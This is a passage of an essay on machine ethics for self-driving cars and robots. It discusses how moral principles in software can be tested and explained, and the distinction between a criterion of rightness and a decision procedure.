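Particularists can accept that people learn moral judgement without accepting that anyone could write down what they learn as a rule in non-moral terms. People also recognise faces reliably but cannot state how. A neural network might acquire moral judgement in the same way, but its engineers would then lose the main advantage of a top-down design, which is a principle they can read.

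For cars, generalism is more convincing than particularism about injury, because a higher risk to somebody is almost always a reason against a manoeuvre, and the few exceptions, such as risks people accept for themselves, are easy to list. The case for particularism is stronger for courtesy, patience and other parts of good driving that crash statistics don't measure. Simple rules also make cars easier for other people to predict. A pedestrian who knows that a car always stops at a crossing can rely on it to stop, even if driving on would occasionally have been better.

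### Testing without agreed answers

Engineers usually test software by comparing its output with the right answer, but moral software seldom has one. Stenseke wrote in 2023 that machine ethics had no general or domain-specific benchmarks, so researchers could evaluate each system only under the conditions of its own experiment. Later studies have used the Moral Machine data as a benchmark, but that benchmark measures agreement with the players. Most papers rely on proofs, simulations or examples instead.

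Training can make an unwanted action very unlikely, whereas a proof can rule it out in every case within the proof's assumptions, including cases that nobody thought to simulate. But Drechsler and Plump stress that such guarantees hold only "relative to the chosen specification and world model". The safe-distance proof, for instance, does not cover a cyclist who falls and stops faster than the assumed limit.

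Proofs can also show that a definition has unexpected consequences. Lindner and colleagues show that, under their definitions, a plan can satisfy do-no-harm and still violate do-no-instrumental-harm, even though causing harm as a means seems to be one way of causing harm. Their example is abstract, but a version of the footbridge case works too. Suppose the big man is standing on a rotten plank and is about to fall in front of the trolley anyway. The bystander pushes him off the plank and onto the track. Do-no-harm permits the push because he would have died without it. Do-no-instrumental-harm forbids it because, if the software deletes his death from the effects of the push, he is standing safely beside the plank, nothing stops the trolley and the five men die.

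Simulations show how a principle behaves when predictions are uncertain and one decision leads to another, conditions that proofs about simple models often leave out. They can reveal that a car stops too often or endangers cyclists more than expected, but they cannot show which principle is right, because somebody has to choose what to measure. Pickering and Burnham's utilitarian rule outperformed the rule it was compared with, but the measure of performance was the quantity the utilitarian rule minimised. Counting how often a car steered at someone previously in no danger would have reversed the ranking.

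Examples such as the trolley cases are used to check a principle's verdict against people's considered judgement. A mismatch is informative. If a principle permits pushing two men off a bridge but forbids pushing one, it plainly needs repair. A match is weaker evidence, because the people who define a principle usually encode the cases as well. Lindner and colleagues test theirs on two dilemmas, and Drechsler and Plump discuss five scenarios of their own. A stricter test would have one group write the principle and a second group encode the cases without having seen it.

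Software engineers also use *metamorphic testing* for programs whose correct output nobody knows. They change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, and check whether the output changes as expected. A car's choice should stay the same if its number plate changes. Making the pedestrian's likely injury worse should never count in favour of the pavement. Adding 27 people who are in no danger should make no difference, yet with some weights it switches the Munich planner's choice from the pavement to the barrier. These tests still rest on moral premises, but people who disagree about maximin and total harm may well agree on those premises.

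### Asking why a car chose one plan over another

A verdict alone does not tell an inspector whether the software reached it for a sensible reason. A *contrastive explanation* gives the reason for choosing one option instead of another that the questioner has in mind. The system built by Krarup and colleagues produces one in five steps:

1. The user suggests a change to the plan and chooses an ethical principle.
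2. The system adds the suggestion to the planning problem as a constraint.
3. The original planner solves the new problem, which gives an alternative plan.
4. The system confirms that this plan would also work in the original situation.
5. It checks both plans against the principle and states the reason for each verdict.

In the case of the robot that lies to make an old man exercise, the system's output is that the original plan is impermissible because lying to him is bad, while the alternative of begging him is permissible because begging is not bad. The user can then suggest another change and repeat the process.

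Such an answer only repeats the modeller's labels, but it lets people see them and object to them. If a car's software reported that it rejected the pavement "because driving on the pavement is bad", an inspector would learn that the pedestrian's risk played no part in the decision. Krarup and colleagues left it to later studies to test whether such explanations help users understand a plan's ethics.

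Ranked values make a procedure's choices easier to explain. Grandi and colleagues point out that one value or set of values always decides between two plans unless they tie, so a single comparison explains the choice. They describe a robot that carries blood around a hospital and finds people blocking its way. It can ask them to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near an operating theatre. The robot's highest value is never to do anything dangerous, followed by never annoying anyone. On a routine delivery it asks, because avoiding annoyance ranks above speed. For an urgent delivery, its operators can rank speed above avoiding annoyance, and it uses the horn. Near the operating theatre it asks even when the delivery is urgent, because safety ranks above both.

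No single value decides the result of a weighted sum, but software can list what each term contributed. With equal weights, the Munich planner's cost is 0.54 higher for the pavement than for the barrier. The maximin term adds 0.65 to the difference, while the Bayes and equality terms together subtract 0.11. An inspector can see from these figures that the planner accepted a higher overall risk to avoid a worse possible injury.

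### A true theory can be a poor procedure

None of these difficulties shows that a moral theory is false. In a 1971 paper on act utilitarianism, R. Eugene Bales argued that philosophers had confused a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes an action right, with a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing what to do. Critics had objected that nobody has time to calculate the consequences of every option. Bales answered that this counts against utilitarianism as a procedure but not as a criterion, just as an action can be the healthiest available even if nobody can work that out in time.

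Peter Railton developed the point in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). Under *subjective consequentialism*, people should work out which action would do the most good and then do it. Under *objective consequentialism*, the right action is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the person chose it. An objective consequentialist may have good reason not to decide by trying to work out which action would do the most good. Railton's analogy is a tennis player who is so intent on winning that he plays badly and would win more often if he thought about the game instead.

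A car can be in the same position. In the worked case, it mounts the pavement because its software estimates a 0.1 chance of hitting the pedestrian. Suppose that when the software gives this estimate, the true chance is 0.1 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The average chance is then 0.3, and the expected harm of mounting the pavement is 0.27, compared with 0.20 for the barrier. The car would do less harm on average if a fixed rule kept it off the pavement and it minimised expected harm between the other two options than if it chose among all three. A utilitarian would therefore have to prefer the rule.

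If the engineers can measure the error, they should correct the estimate to 0.3, and the calculating car would then choose the barrier too. But emergencies of any one kind are so rare that the engineers may not have enough data, and until they do, a utilitarian has a reason to keep the rule. The rule will sometimes do more harm than calculation would have done. In such a case, an objective consequentialist has to say that the car took the wrong action by following the best available procedure. This position is coherent but hard to explain to the person the car injured.

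The distinction also lets designers use the criterion to compare whole procedures, rather than to evaluate each trajectory in milliseconds. They can spend months on the comparison, using crash records and as much computing power as they can get. They still need probabilities, a measure of harm and a view about how to weigh one person's injury against another's. But they have time to find mistakes, and other people can check their work before the car goes on the road.

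Separating how a car decides from what makes its action right suits consequentialism best, because a consequentialist can approve of any procedure with good enough results, whatever reasoning it uses. For a Kantian, the two are harder to separate, because the reason for an action helps determine whether it is permissible. If a manufacturer adopted a rule against pavement driving only because lawsuits are expensive, the car would protect pedestrians just as well as one whose makers respected them. The Kantian would still want to know why the manufacturer chose the rule, which nobody could learn from the car's behaviour.
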